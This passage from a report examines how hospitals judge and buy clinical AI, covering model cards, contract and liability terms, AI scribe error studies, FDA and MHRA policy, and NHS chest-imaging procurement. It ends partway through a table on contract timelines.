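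Both duties end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing them in December 2025 and finalised the decision on 26 October 2026. The new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is usually called HTI-5. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. It also ends federal audits of how developers monitor their models for drift, a change in performance over time, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

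Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside.

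The commenters were probably right. The high accuracy Epic reported for its first sepsis model depended on defining sepsis by billing codes. A committee that knew this would have had good reason to test the model before switching it on. FDA oversight is also a poor substitute for the rule, because some of the prediction tools in record systems either aren't covered by device law or are covered but the FDA doesn't actively enforce it for them.

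Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that ONC dropped a plan to remove the privacy and security criteria after healthcare providers objected. Small and rural providers were especially worried, because they have little bargaining power to get such features into a contract. They have just as little power to demand a description of the training data. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, welcomed several of the rule's changes in general terms.

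### One model card in detail

A model card is a short, structured description of an AI model. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a voluntary template that it designed partly to help suppliers meet HTI-1. The completed example in CHAI's *Applied Model Card* (2024) is for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which checks adults' head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and notifies radiologists of suspected bleeds so that they can read those scans first.

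| Question | What the card contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Sorting the queue, not diagnosis; for trained specialists only | Very little |
| How accurate is it? | Sensitivity 96.15% and specificity 94.83%, on 220 cases from five American sites | Accuracy on small bleeds and on different scanners |
| How fast is it? | An average of 33.5 seconds to notify the radiologist, against 267.6 for an earlier device | Whether anyone reads the scan or treats the patient sooner |
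| What data did Aidoc use to develop it? | More than 10,000 scans, mostly from 2021 and 2022 | The names of the data partners and the exact size of the training set |
| Does it work equally well for everyone? | No significant differences by age, gender or location | Results by race, which Aidoc did not have |
| What could go wrong? | Radiologists may lose time | Harm to patients |
| Who monitors it? | An Aidoc team, 24 hours a day | What the team has found, and when it would tell a hospital |

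A hospital needs to adjust the accuracy figures for how common bleeds are among its own scans. Only one pair of whole numbers fits both percentages and the total, so the software must have caught 100 of 104 bleeds and correctly passed 110 of 116 scans without one. Almost half the test scans therefore showed a bleed, far more than an ordinary emergency department would see. If 5% of a hospital's scans showed one, the software would correctly flag about 48 scans in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 49. Specificity could be as low as 89%, the bottom of its confidence interval, in which case only about a third of the flags would be correct. The card lists positive predictive value as one of the study's measures but gives no figure for it.

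The finding about age, gender and location is weaker than it looks, because the software missed only four bleeds. If 52 of the bleeds had been in men and 52 in women, the difference would not have been statistically significant even if all four missed bleeds had been in women (p ≈ 0.12 by Fisher's exact test). The test was too small to detect anything but a very large disparity. Yet the card lists "None" under known biases, while also reporting that data on race were unavailable.

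The entry on risks is the least satisfactory. It describes a missed bleed as a possible delay for the radiologist. A clinical safety officer would want to know what happens to a patient whose scan stays at the back of the queue because the software did not flag it. The hospital would have to work that out for its own hazard log.

CHAI calls the card a draft and warns that its examples are still under review. The card is more useful than a sales brochure because it gives the study's size and confidence intervals and links to the FDA's summary. A buyer could get many of the missing details by asking a few follow-up questions, such as how many of the 104 bleeds were small and how many of those the software found. The names of the data partners are harder to get because Aidoc treats them as confidential. Without them, a hospital cannot easily judge whether the training patients resembled its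 own.

### Certification for hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI for buyers on the responsible use of AI. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as not binding and lists its topics as governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias. The Joint Commission (2025) also warns that even FDA-authorised software can disrupt established ways of working and lead to errors.

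A voluntary certification followed in 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers a hospital's governance, data management, work on risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. It does not certify individual AI products, so a supplier cannot use it to show that its software is safe. The certification might still improve suppliers' documents indirectly, because one of CHAI's accompanying playbooks covers managing outside suppliers, and a hospital that follows it is likely to ask them harder questions.

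### Contract terms that turn evidence into duties

A model card shows that the supplier monitors its software, but only a contract can oblige the supplier to share what it finds. According to HTN, the National Commission that reviewed British AI regulation recommended that contracts set out the risk controls each side will provide. The table gives invented examples of five useful contract terms for software that ranks chest X-rays.

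| Term | Example | What the hospital can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model, with test results for each type of X-ray machine | Run the new model in shadow mode and reopen the hazard log |
| Access to performance data | The supplier sends monthly counts of X-rays analysed, flagged and rejected, by machine and software version | Spot a sudden rise in flags from one machine |
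| Incident notification | The supplier reports within two working days any fault, at any customer, that could delay a diagnosis | Look for the same fault before it harms a local patient |
| Right to suspend use | The hospital can switch the ranking off at once on safety grounds, and pays nothing while it is off | Stop first and investigate afterwards |
| Indemnity | The supplier pays for claims caused by a fault in its software, up to £10 million, and keeps insurance for that amount | Recover money it has paid to a patient |

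Notice of a new model is of little use if the supplier updates every customer on the same day regardless, so the hospital also needs the right to delay the change or go back to the old version. Suppliers can reasonably object that maintaining many versions is expensive and that security fixes cannot wait a month. A sensible compromise would let them install security fixes immediately but require them to wait before changing the model.

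Suppliers and hospitals have to share performance data with each other because neither can calculate the error rate alone. The supplier knows which X-rays its software flagged but usually not which patients turned out to have cancer, while the hospital knows the diagnoses but may not keep the software's output.

Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted decisions on whether to pay for treatment shows how much a buyer can learn from such records. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers.

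A contract can also give a supplier's documents legal weight. Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to require the 31 source attributes in their purchase agreements, and again whenever the model changes. If the supplier warrants that the answers are accurate, a false answer becomes a breach of contract. Large health systems can probably get such terms, but a small rural hospital will often have to accept the supplier's standard contract unless it buys as part of a group.

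### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

Suppose the software ranks a cancer as routine, a radiologist reads the X-ray eight weeks late, and the patient sues. In England, NHS Resolution's 2026 guidance considers a claim against the trust far more likely than one against the developer. The guidance also confirms that NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in care that involves AI. They cover pilots and research on NHS patients, and staff who use a tool without the trust's approval, but they do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. The patient's compensation therefore does not depend on whether a small software company can afford it.

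The patient would still have to show negligence, and no court decision has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether staff used it in line with their training and the product's authorisation, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to read what suppliers send them, because a documented warning can help them prevent harm and can become evidence against them if they ignore it.

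The manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if its software failed. But NHS Resolution warns that this law may not cover delayed harm, and that harm from some AI devices may not become clear for several years. It advises trusts to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree on a clear way to recover money after a claim. A trust that agrees to carry the risk itself could face extra liability. Trusts should also be able to find out which version of a tool was in use at any given time, since otherwise it could be very hard to prove that a particular update caused the harm.

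The United States has no equivalent national scheme for its hospitals, which rely on malpractice insurance or their own reserves. A patient can sue the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, mostly under state law. Claims against manufacturers depend partly on how the FDA authorised the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims that a 510(k) device was unsafe, because the FDA had compared the device with an older one and had not established that it was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that premarket approval blocks most such claims.

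Most authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so their makers generally lack the protection that premarket approval gives. A patient would still have to prove that a defect in the software caused the harm, which is difficult when a doctor also looked at the image. The contract between hospital and supplier can determine which of them ultimately bears the cost, though it cannot stop the patient from suing either.

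### Do standard documents save work or reward form-filling?

Standard documents can save some work. If the 66 trusts in the NHS chest X-ray programme each spent five working days checking the same product's encryption, data storage and accessibility, they would spend 330 days on questions with the same answer everywhere. NHS England is exploring a central store for completed forms and a certification scheme to reduce this duplication, though it does not currently endorse any private certificate. Suppliers benefit too. Demetri Giannikopoulos, an Aidoc executive, told CHAI that its model card would "reduce redundancies in procurement".

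Giannikopoulos also belonged to the group that designed the card, as CHAI (2024) acknowledges. It makes sense to involve suppliers because they know what information they can realistically produce, but they also benefit from a form that lets them answer "proprietary".

The argument that forms reward form-filling is strongest for questions that call for judgement. A supplier can write "None" under known biases, and a buyer who only checks for blanks will treat that the same as a table of results. A company with a large compliance department may then look better than one with a better product. Shared checks can also spread mistakes. If 66 trusts rely on one review and the reviewer missed something, all 66 have the same problem.

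Standard forms are worth having for facts that do not vary between hospitals, such as how the supplier encrypts data. They are much less useful for accuracy and clinical risk, which depend on each hospital's patients, equipment and staff. A hospital could accept the national form as it stands and focus on one page of extra questions about results on its own types of scanner, how many false alarms to expect at its own rate of disease, and the date of the next model update.

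## How can a hospital judge a product built on a general-purpose language model?

X-ray software answers one or two fixed questions about one kind of image, so a tester can count how many answers are right. An ambient scribe or a chat tool is much harder to test because no test set covers everything people might say or type to it. There is also no single correct note to compare with a scribe's draft, since two good doctors would write different notes.

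Generative AI devices can also respond differently to similar inputs, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a patient's allergy 2% of the times it processes the same recording. A tester who runs the recording once has a 98% chance of missing the error, and even 50 runs would reveal it only about 64% of the time.

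Language models also invent things, which developers call hallucination. A model can write that a patient takes methadone when the patient doesn't. X-ray software can mistake a rib for a tumour, but it can't make up a prescription. The company selling the product often builds it on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products share. Another developer owns that model and can change it.

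Ambient scribes have all of these problems. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The clinician edits and approves the note before it enters the patient's record. Mistakes can start at any step. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns about regional accents and speech disorders, and about software that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

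### When a scribe is a medical device

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides what counts as a device. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, works through nine examples, including these:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
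| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the consultation and the patient's record | No |
| Offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The products in the first and fifth rows can be the same software. Their legal status depends on their intended purpose, which the MHRA takes from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer that makes medical claims elsewhere. Manufacturers must reconsider a product's status every time they change the product.

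The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar technologies could face different rules depending on how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Both complaints seem fair, since an omitted allergy is just as dangerous however the product is marketed. But device status might change less than the critics hope. A scribe that provides a direct diagnosis belongs in Class IIa, but a plain summariser would probably fall in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products.

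### What NHS England asks for

NHS England's requirements apply whether or not an AI scribe counts as a medical device. Suppliers can join a national registry if they declare that they meet its conditions. They must complete the DCB0129 safety work and the DTAC form, build in safeguards against use beyond the intended purpose, and supply evidence of real benefit in the kind of NHS setting where they want to sell. NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier, so hospital staff still have to read the documents themselves.

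The hospital needs its usual safety case, hazard log and data protection assessment. It should connect the scribe to its patient-record system, because copying and pasting can put a note in the wrong record. It should also confirm that the product works with local accents, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These rules also apply to pilots, which can last up to four months.

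The two bodies also wrote to hospital leaders on the day the MHRA published its guidance. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks for contracts that let the hospital audit the supplier and manage changes in what the product does, including when the AI model changes.

In an AI scribe's hazard log, the main control for almost every hazard will be a clinician reading the draft. The hospital therefore needs to know how often drafts contain errors and how reliably clinicians correct them.

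### Scoring a drafted note

UC Davis Health, in California, tried a low-effort way to judge one such product, an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each physician to assess 20 drafts from their own clinics, and the physicians assessed 356 in all. They checked each draft for omissions, inventions, real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included, and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds.

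| Error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it risked serious harm (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invention | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrong inclusion | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 32.0% | 5.3% |

Invented details were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. In another, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A third contained an instruction to have blood taken in one week, when the doctor had meant one week before the next appointment.

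Of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) were seriously wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 8.2%. At 5.3%, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. The method probably undercounts omissions, because a doctor can see an invented sentence but has to remember what is missing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare each note with a transcript of the visit, which would be slower but more reliable.

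Editing records are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because an unedited draft may have needed no changes or may not have been read. Physicians left 14.9% of the UC Davis drafts with editing data unchanged. In an Australian trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of the output unmodified. A hospital could learn more by having a second clinician check a sample of the unedited notes.

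Hospitals can compare products by testing them on simulated consultations. In a study led by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' notes on a 50-point scale. The AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

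The raters did not know who or what had written each note. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. These difficulties are normal in a hospital, so the test was reasonable. But it compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes, and in practice a clinician would edit the draft.

Human scoring is too slow for thousands of notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports quality scores for 7,966 notes at the University of Wisconsin, apparently assigned by a language model. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, on what seems to be a five-point scale. This method is practical for tracking quality over time, but it provides weaker evidence of safety because an average can hide a few dangerous notes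 and the scoring model may miss the same kinds of errors as the AI scribe.

### How much time do scribes save?

Two randomised trials, both from late 2025, compared scribes with ordinary note-taking. A much larger observational study followed in 2026.

| Study | Participants | Difference in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 238 physicians in three groups, including the DAX and control groups | 9.5% less (95% interval 1.8–17.2%) |
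| UCLA trial, Microsoft DAX | The same trial | 1.7% less, which could easily be chance |
| Wisconsin trial, Abridge | 66 clinicians, who started using the scribe in three waves | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day (15–26) |
| Observational study at five US centres | 8,581 clinicians, of whom 21% adopted a scribe | 16 minutes less per eight-hour session |

The UCLA figures come from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, while the control group cut theirs by 18. The difference of 23 seconds adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 patients, but physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per use is probably larger. Clinicians in Wisconsin, where median use was 71%, saved more time.

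AI scribes have not clearly reduced the time clinicians spend working after hours. In the Wisconsin trial, the reduction was no longer statistically significant once Afshar and Baumann removed distorted extreme values. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports no significant change in after-hours time in the observational study either. That study also did not assess the quality of notes. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion did fall, from 56.1% to 35.4%, although they had volunteered for the trial and knew when they had the scribe.

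The financial case for an AI scribe depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of human scribes in two emergency departments, where documentation time fell by 36%. UW Health in Wisconsin has cut the number of clinicians who use remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and the cost of those scribes by $4.4 million. A hospital that replaces human scribes may therefore save a lot of money even if its doctors save no time.

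The UCLA physicians reported that both products "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. UCLA Health mentions one mild patient safety event but gives no cause. That is one in about 15,000 uses, but the count only includes harm that somebody noticed and connected with the note.

### Chat tools without a safety review

The VA runs hospitals for US military veterans. It gave staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they could use with patient information. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned of a patient safety risk in January in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

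The VA could not measure how much staff used the tools for patient care, so the OIG looked at an internal app where staff shared prompts, the instructions they give to a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. The VA did not centrally check the prompts or their outputs.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed the ambient scribe it was piloting as "high-impact", so the pilot included testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. The VA had not classed its chat tools that way, so they got none of these safeguards, even though staff were using them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The VA's Office of Inspector General called the comparison flawed, because chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages.

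The leaders had a reason for their approach, since federal policy required agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader described pushing risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. Their approach has some merit, because a ban might drive staff to public chatbots that are worse at protecting patients' data. But the same policy also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and an individual doctor cannot see a pattern of errors across a national health system.

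The VA probably couldn't have seen one either. Its incident system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the OIG found no mention of AI in it. Reports had no category for AI, and staff may file an incident under what happened to the patient without recording that a chat tool was involved. The VA also couldn't identify which records contain AI-written text. The absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and these gaps help explain why well-documented cases of harm with a known cause are scarce.

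The OIG cites a 2025 study of AI-written clinical text that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations rated major. This rate can't be compared directly with the 11.5% at UC Davis, because the study counted sentences and UC Davis counted notes. If a note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, a 1.5% rate per sentence means that about 26% of notes contain at least one hallucination. A buyer should always ask a supplier whether it counted sentences or notes.

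After the January warning, the VA gave its patient safety centre a place on an AI committee and planned an AI category for incident reports. It aims to have guidance on clinical use of the chat tools by April 2027. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other documents. They used evaluated prompts and checked the output against the originals, which are roughly the safeguards they wanted the VA's clinical staff to have.

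### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still working out how to review products like these. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. According to its web page, it proposes no change of policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

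*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes assessing risk on two axes. One is the activity that the software performs, which has four levels. The table illustrates these levels with invented examples.

| Activity | Example | Who could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains what a cholesterol result means | The reader, before deciding anything |
| Directs an action | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital | The patient, who may not know better |
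| Takes an action under professional supervision | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to approve | The doctor, if the doctor reads it properly |
| Fully autonomous | Changes an insulin dose by itself | Nobody, until the patient feels the effect |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A wrong explanation of a cholesterol result would probably do limited harm, while a wrong insulin dose could kill the patient. The FDA would expect more evidence as a product moves up either axis. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each combination needs, or how the combinations relate to the three existing device classes. The FDA's paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices.

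The proposed evaluation draws on how doctors qualify. First, the manufacturer benchmarks the product with standard, reusable tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. Benchmarks cannot show how real users and patients will behave, so the next step is clinical confirmation, which could involve past patients' data, shadow mode, actors playing patients, review by clinicians or a prospective study.

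For a scribe that suggests diagnoses, the benchmark might be 500 recorded consultations with an agreed list of facts and reasonable diagnoses for each. Clinical confirmation might then be a month in shadow mode, with clinicians comparing the scribe's suggestions with their own. Lenz points out that these steps are essentially the verification and validation device makers already do, under new names. She also argues that the paper skips the earlier question of how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance when the output varies.

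The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. This would get useful products to patients sooner, and some problems appear only in real use. Lenz doubts the FDA will do this, because it has suggested similar arrangements before and has been reluctant to adopt them.

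Accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes sense only if the monitoring works. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 drafts a month, of which 5% normally contain a serious error, and investigates if it finds 10 or more with such errors. If the error rate doubles, the hospital has only about a 55% chance of noticing in the first month. With 400 drafts and a threshold of 30, the chance rises to about 96%. A regulator that accepts this exchange would have to require samples of that size, because the VA's experience suggests that hospitals won't review that many drafts on their own.

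The paper also covers agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software. The FDA proposes no separate rules for them but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. They probably do, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and each step depends on the last, it completes the task correctly only about 90% of the time. NHS England already expects AI scribes to start ordering medicines and tests.

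### How people responded

The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds of comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total at more than 500. The AMA, which represents American physicians, wants risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few people would disagree with that aim, and the arguments are about the details.

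One of them concerns tools that patients use directly. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of tighter controls for these tools because patients are less able to recognise a mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes any presumption that such tools are riskier. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation-model developers, would instead consider how a tool's output leads to action. It distinguishes a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at the next appointment from one that recommends changing a medication now.

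That distinction is sensible, but it may not change many results. When a patient acts on advice at home, usually no professional has checked it for errors, so the Chamber's own test would often lead to the tighter controls.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because passing an assessment would imply that software has general, human-like competence. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This seems right. A medical licence is informative partly because people who pass its exams usually have other abilities that the exams don't test, and nobody has shown that this holds for language models. The Chamber's other requests include objective criteria for placing a product on each axis, and attention to unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies.

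### Is it enough to test the finished product?

The FDA's paper keeps the principle that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever foundation model it contains. This makes sense because two AI scribes can use the same model but differ in their microphones, instructions, templates and checks. If one of them displays the relevant part of the transcript beside each sentence of the note, clinicians will probably catch more invented statements, and testing the model alone would not reveal that difference.

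The principle has two weaknesses. First, products that share a model can share its faults. A hospital might buy a scribe, a letter-writing tool and a record summariser from three suppliers and assume that their errors are unrelated, when all three mishandle drug doses in the same way. Second, the model's developer is better placed to look for rare faults, because ruling them out takes so many tests.

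The FDA's suggested remedy is a voluntary master file. The developer of a foundation model would send the FDA information about the model, perhaps as a model card, and could let device makers refer to the file in their own submissions. Device makers would then not have to document a model they did not build. But a developer could decline to take part, and the file would mainly inform the FDA, so a hospital would still need to get the information from its supplier.

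The other weakness is that a finished product can still change. Afshar and Baumann could not control updates to their scribe and were not told about them. They could not assume that it worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2, so they tracked documentation measures over rolling two-week periods and looked for sudden changes. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in someone else's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. A predetermined change control plan gives a manufacturer a procedure for its own changes, but the manufacturer can apply that procedure to a foundation model only if it knows the model has changed.

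A hospital can do some of this checking itself. It could record 50 simulated consultations, with local accents and some background noise, and list the facts that each note must contain, such as allergies, doses and follow-up dates. Staff would run every recording through the product several times before it goes live, again whenever the supplier announces an update, and once a month to catch unannounced changes. Fifty recordings are far too few to measure rare errors, but they would probably show if a new version had started leaving out allergies.

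## On what evidence have hospitals actually accepted AI systems?

A hospital can collect good evidence about an AI system and still choose it for other reasons. Some evidence is required, meaning the hospital is not allowed to go ahead without it, and some is consulted, meaning somebody reads it while deciding. Evidence changes a decision only if the hospital would have chosen differently with different evidence. For example, a tender may require a security certificate that doesn't affect which bidder wins, because every bidder has one.

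Finding out what changed a hospital's decision is much harder than finding out what the rules require. People may not know what persuaded them, and may prefer to give an interviewer a respectable reason. The most useful studies therefore compare what buyers said with what they did.

### The NHS chest-diagnostics programme

The fullest study of real purchases is the evaluation of NHS England's £21 million programme for chest AI. Between March and September 2024, Ramsay and colleagues studied 10 of the regional imaging networks that bought AI for their trusts. They carried out 51 interviews and 57 observations, and analysed 166 documents. They also studied two trusts in each of three networks.

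The researchers had the specification and scoring summary for every purchase, which are good evidence of what the panels decided. They mostly observed governance and planning meetings, so their account of why panels preferred one bid to another seems to rest on the summaries and on interviews. Two networks did not take part, one of them because it was having serious trouble with implementation, so the programme as a whole may have gone less smoothly than the sample suggests.

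The study can also show only a limited amount about why hospitals accept AI at all, because the programme's money was for chest AI. The panels had to choose a product but did not have to decide whether the money would be better spent on another radiologist. National policy had largely settled that question. According to Civil Service World, NHS England designed the fund to avoid small trials and put AI into everyday practice. Staff told the researchers that the main reasons for the programme were waiting times, staff shortages and political interest in AI.

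### How the panels scored the bids

Each network received between four and nine bids, with an average of 6.6. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, list the criteria, their weights and how the winning suppliers ranked on each:

| Criterion | Networks using it | Weight in the total score | Winners' rank on this criterion |
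|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 40–80% | First to third |
| Price | 10 | 20–50% | First to seventh |
| Social value | 6 | 10% | First, where reported |
| Cultural fit | 5 | 10% | First to fifth |
| Sustainability | 1 | 10% | First |

In most networks the winner came first on quality and did less well on price, while in a minority it did better on price than on quality. Quality here means the marks that a panel gave to a written bid. No panel measured the products' accuracy on the same X-rays, so a supplier with good bid writers could score well on quality with an average product. The results therefore don't show that hospitals put buying the best product ahead of cost.

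Every network had to consider equality, diversity and inclusion, including whether a tool might work worse for some groups of patients. Interviewees said this generally did not change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking". The scoring weights help explain why. Suppose quality counts for 60% of the score, price for 30%, and social value, including health inequalities, for 10%. If two suppliers tie on price and one leads by 10 points out of 100 on quality, the other needs a 60-point lead on social value to catch up. Panels rarely see a gap that large when every bidder submits a competent equality statement.

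A network that wanted evidence about patient groups to affect its choice could instead set a minimum standard, such as results for each major ethnic group in the local population. A supplier without those results would then fail, however well it did on other criteria. Few products might pass, though, because even large tests often include too few patients from each group.

### Why the bids were hard to tell apart

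Some panel members told the researchers that they lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and their ability to distinguish between bids. Suppliers sent large amounts of supporting material, some of it very technical, and panel members worried about missing important details. Some networks responded by asking each member to score only the criteria in their own field. This makes the reading manageable, but it leaves fewer people able to notice problems that span fields, such as an accuracy claim that depends on an IT connection the hospital does not have.

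Suppliers also included little in their bids about the hospitals that would use the product. Their diagrams of how the software would connect to local systems did not match the systems described in the specification. One radiologist thought the networks' own questions were partly to blame, because they were less specific than the panel had believed.

Another radiologist said that the many companies in the market were "all providing very similar outcomes", which made it extremely difficult to pick the best. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports a 2026 study that casts doubt on this. The study compared commercial products for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays, and found that they showed minimal agreement and often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often with many more false alarms. The study appeared after the networks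 had chosen, but it suggests that the bids looked alike because the documents were alike, even though the products may have differed a lot.

Panel members thought a demonstration on the local imaging system would have helped. Some networks invited suppliers to give presentations, while others decided from documents alone. A demonstration can reveal a poor connection or a confusing display, but the supplier can choose images that make its product look good.

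Running each shortlisted product on the same 1,000 consecutive local X-rays would be more informative. If 1% of the patients had cancer, the test would contain only about ten cancers, far too few to rank the products by sensitivity. But if one product flagged 110 X-rays and another flagged 220, the panel would learn that the second would create about twice as much extra work. Suppliers would have to connect their software before they knew whether they had won, so a network could reasonably limit this test to two or three finalists.

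### Two suppliers out of sixteen

Sixteen suppliers bid for contracts with the networks in the study, but only two were chosen. Six networks chose one supplier and three chose the other. The tenth network was still buying when the researchers finished collecting data.

Nine separate panels probably did not settle on two companies by chance. The two may have had the best products or the most experience with the NHS, but the panels were also not fully independent. NHS England gave them a template for the specification, experienced networks shared their questions, and network leads met every week. Panels that ask similar questions and receive similar documents tend to reach similar answers, including similar mistakes, so a hospital should not treat nine purchases as nine independent tests of a product.

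In some networks, clinicians also preferred a supplier their trust already worked with. Ramsay and colleagues consider independent scoring important for preventing such a preference from deciding the result for the whole network. The preference may be reasonable, since a trust that has worked with a company for two years knows how quickly it fixes faults. The other trusts had no such experience, but a formal reference from the trust that did would have let them all weigh it.

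Evidence about local needs influenced what networks bought. Five networks wanted software that could also spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes. This function was a priority where trusts had recorded many safety incidents involving misplaced feeding tubes. The ability to prioritise cases was important where trusts had long waiting lists.

### Why it took so long

NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and start using the software the next month. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely took much longer:

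| | Contract signed | Software in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
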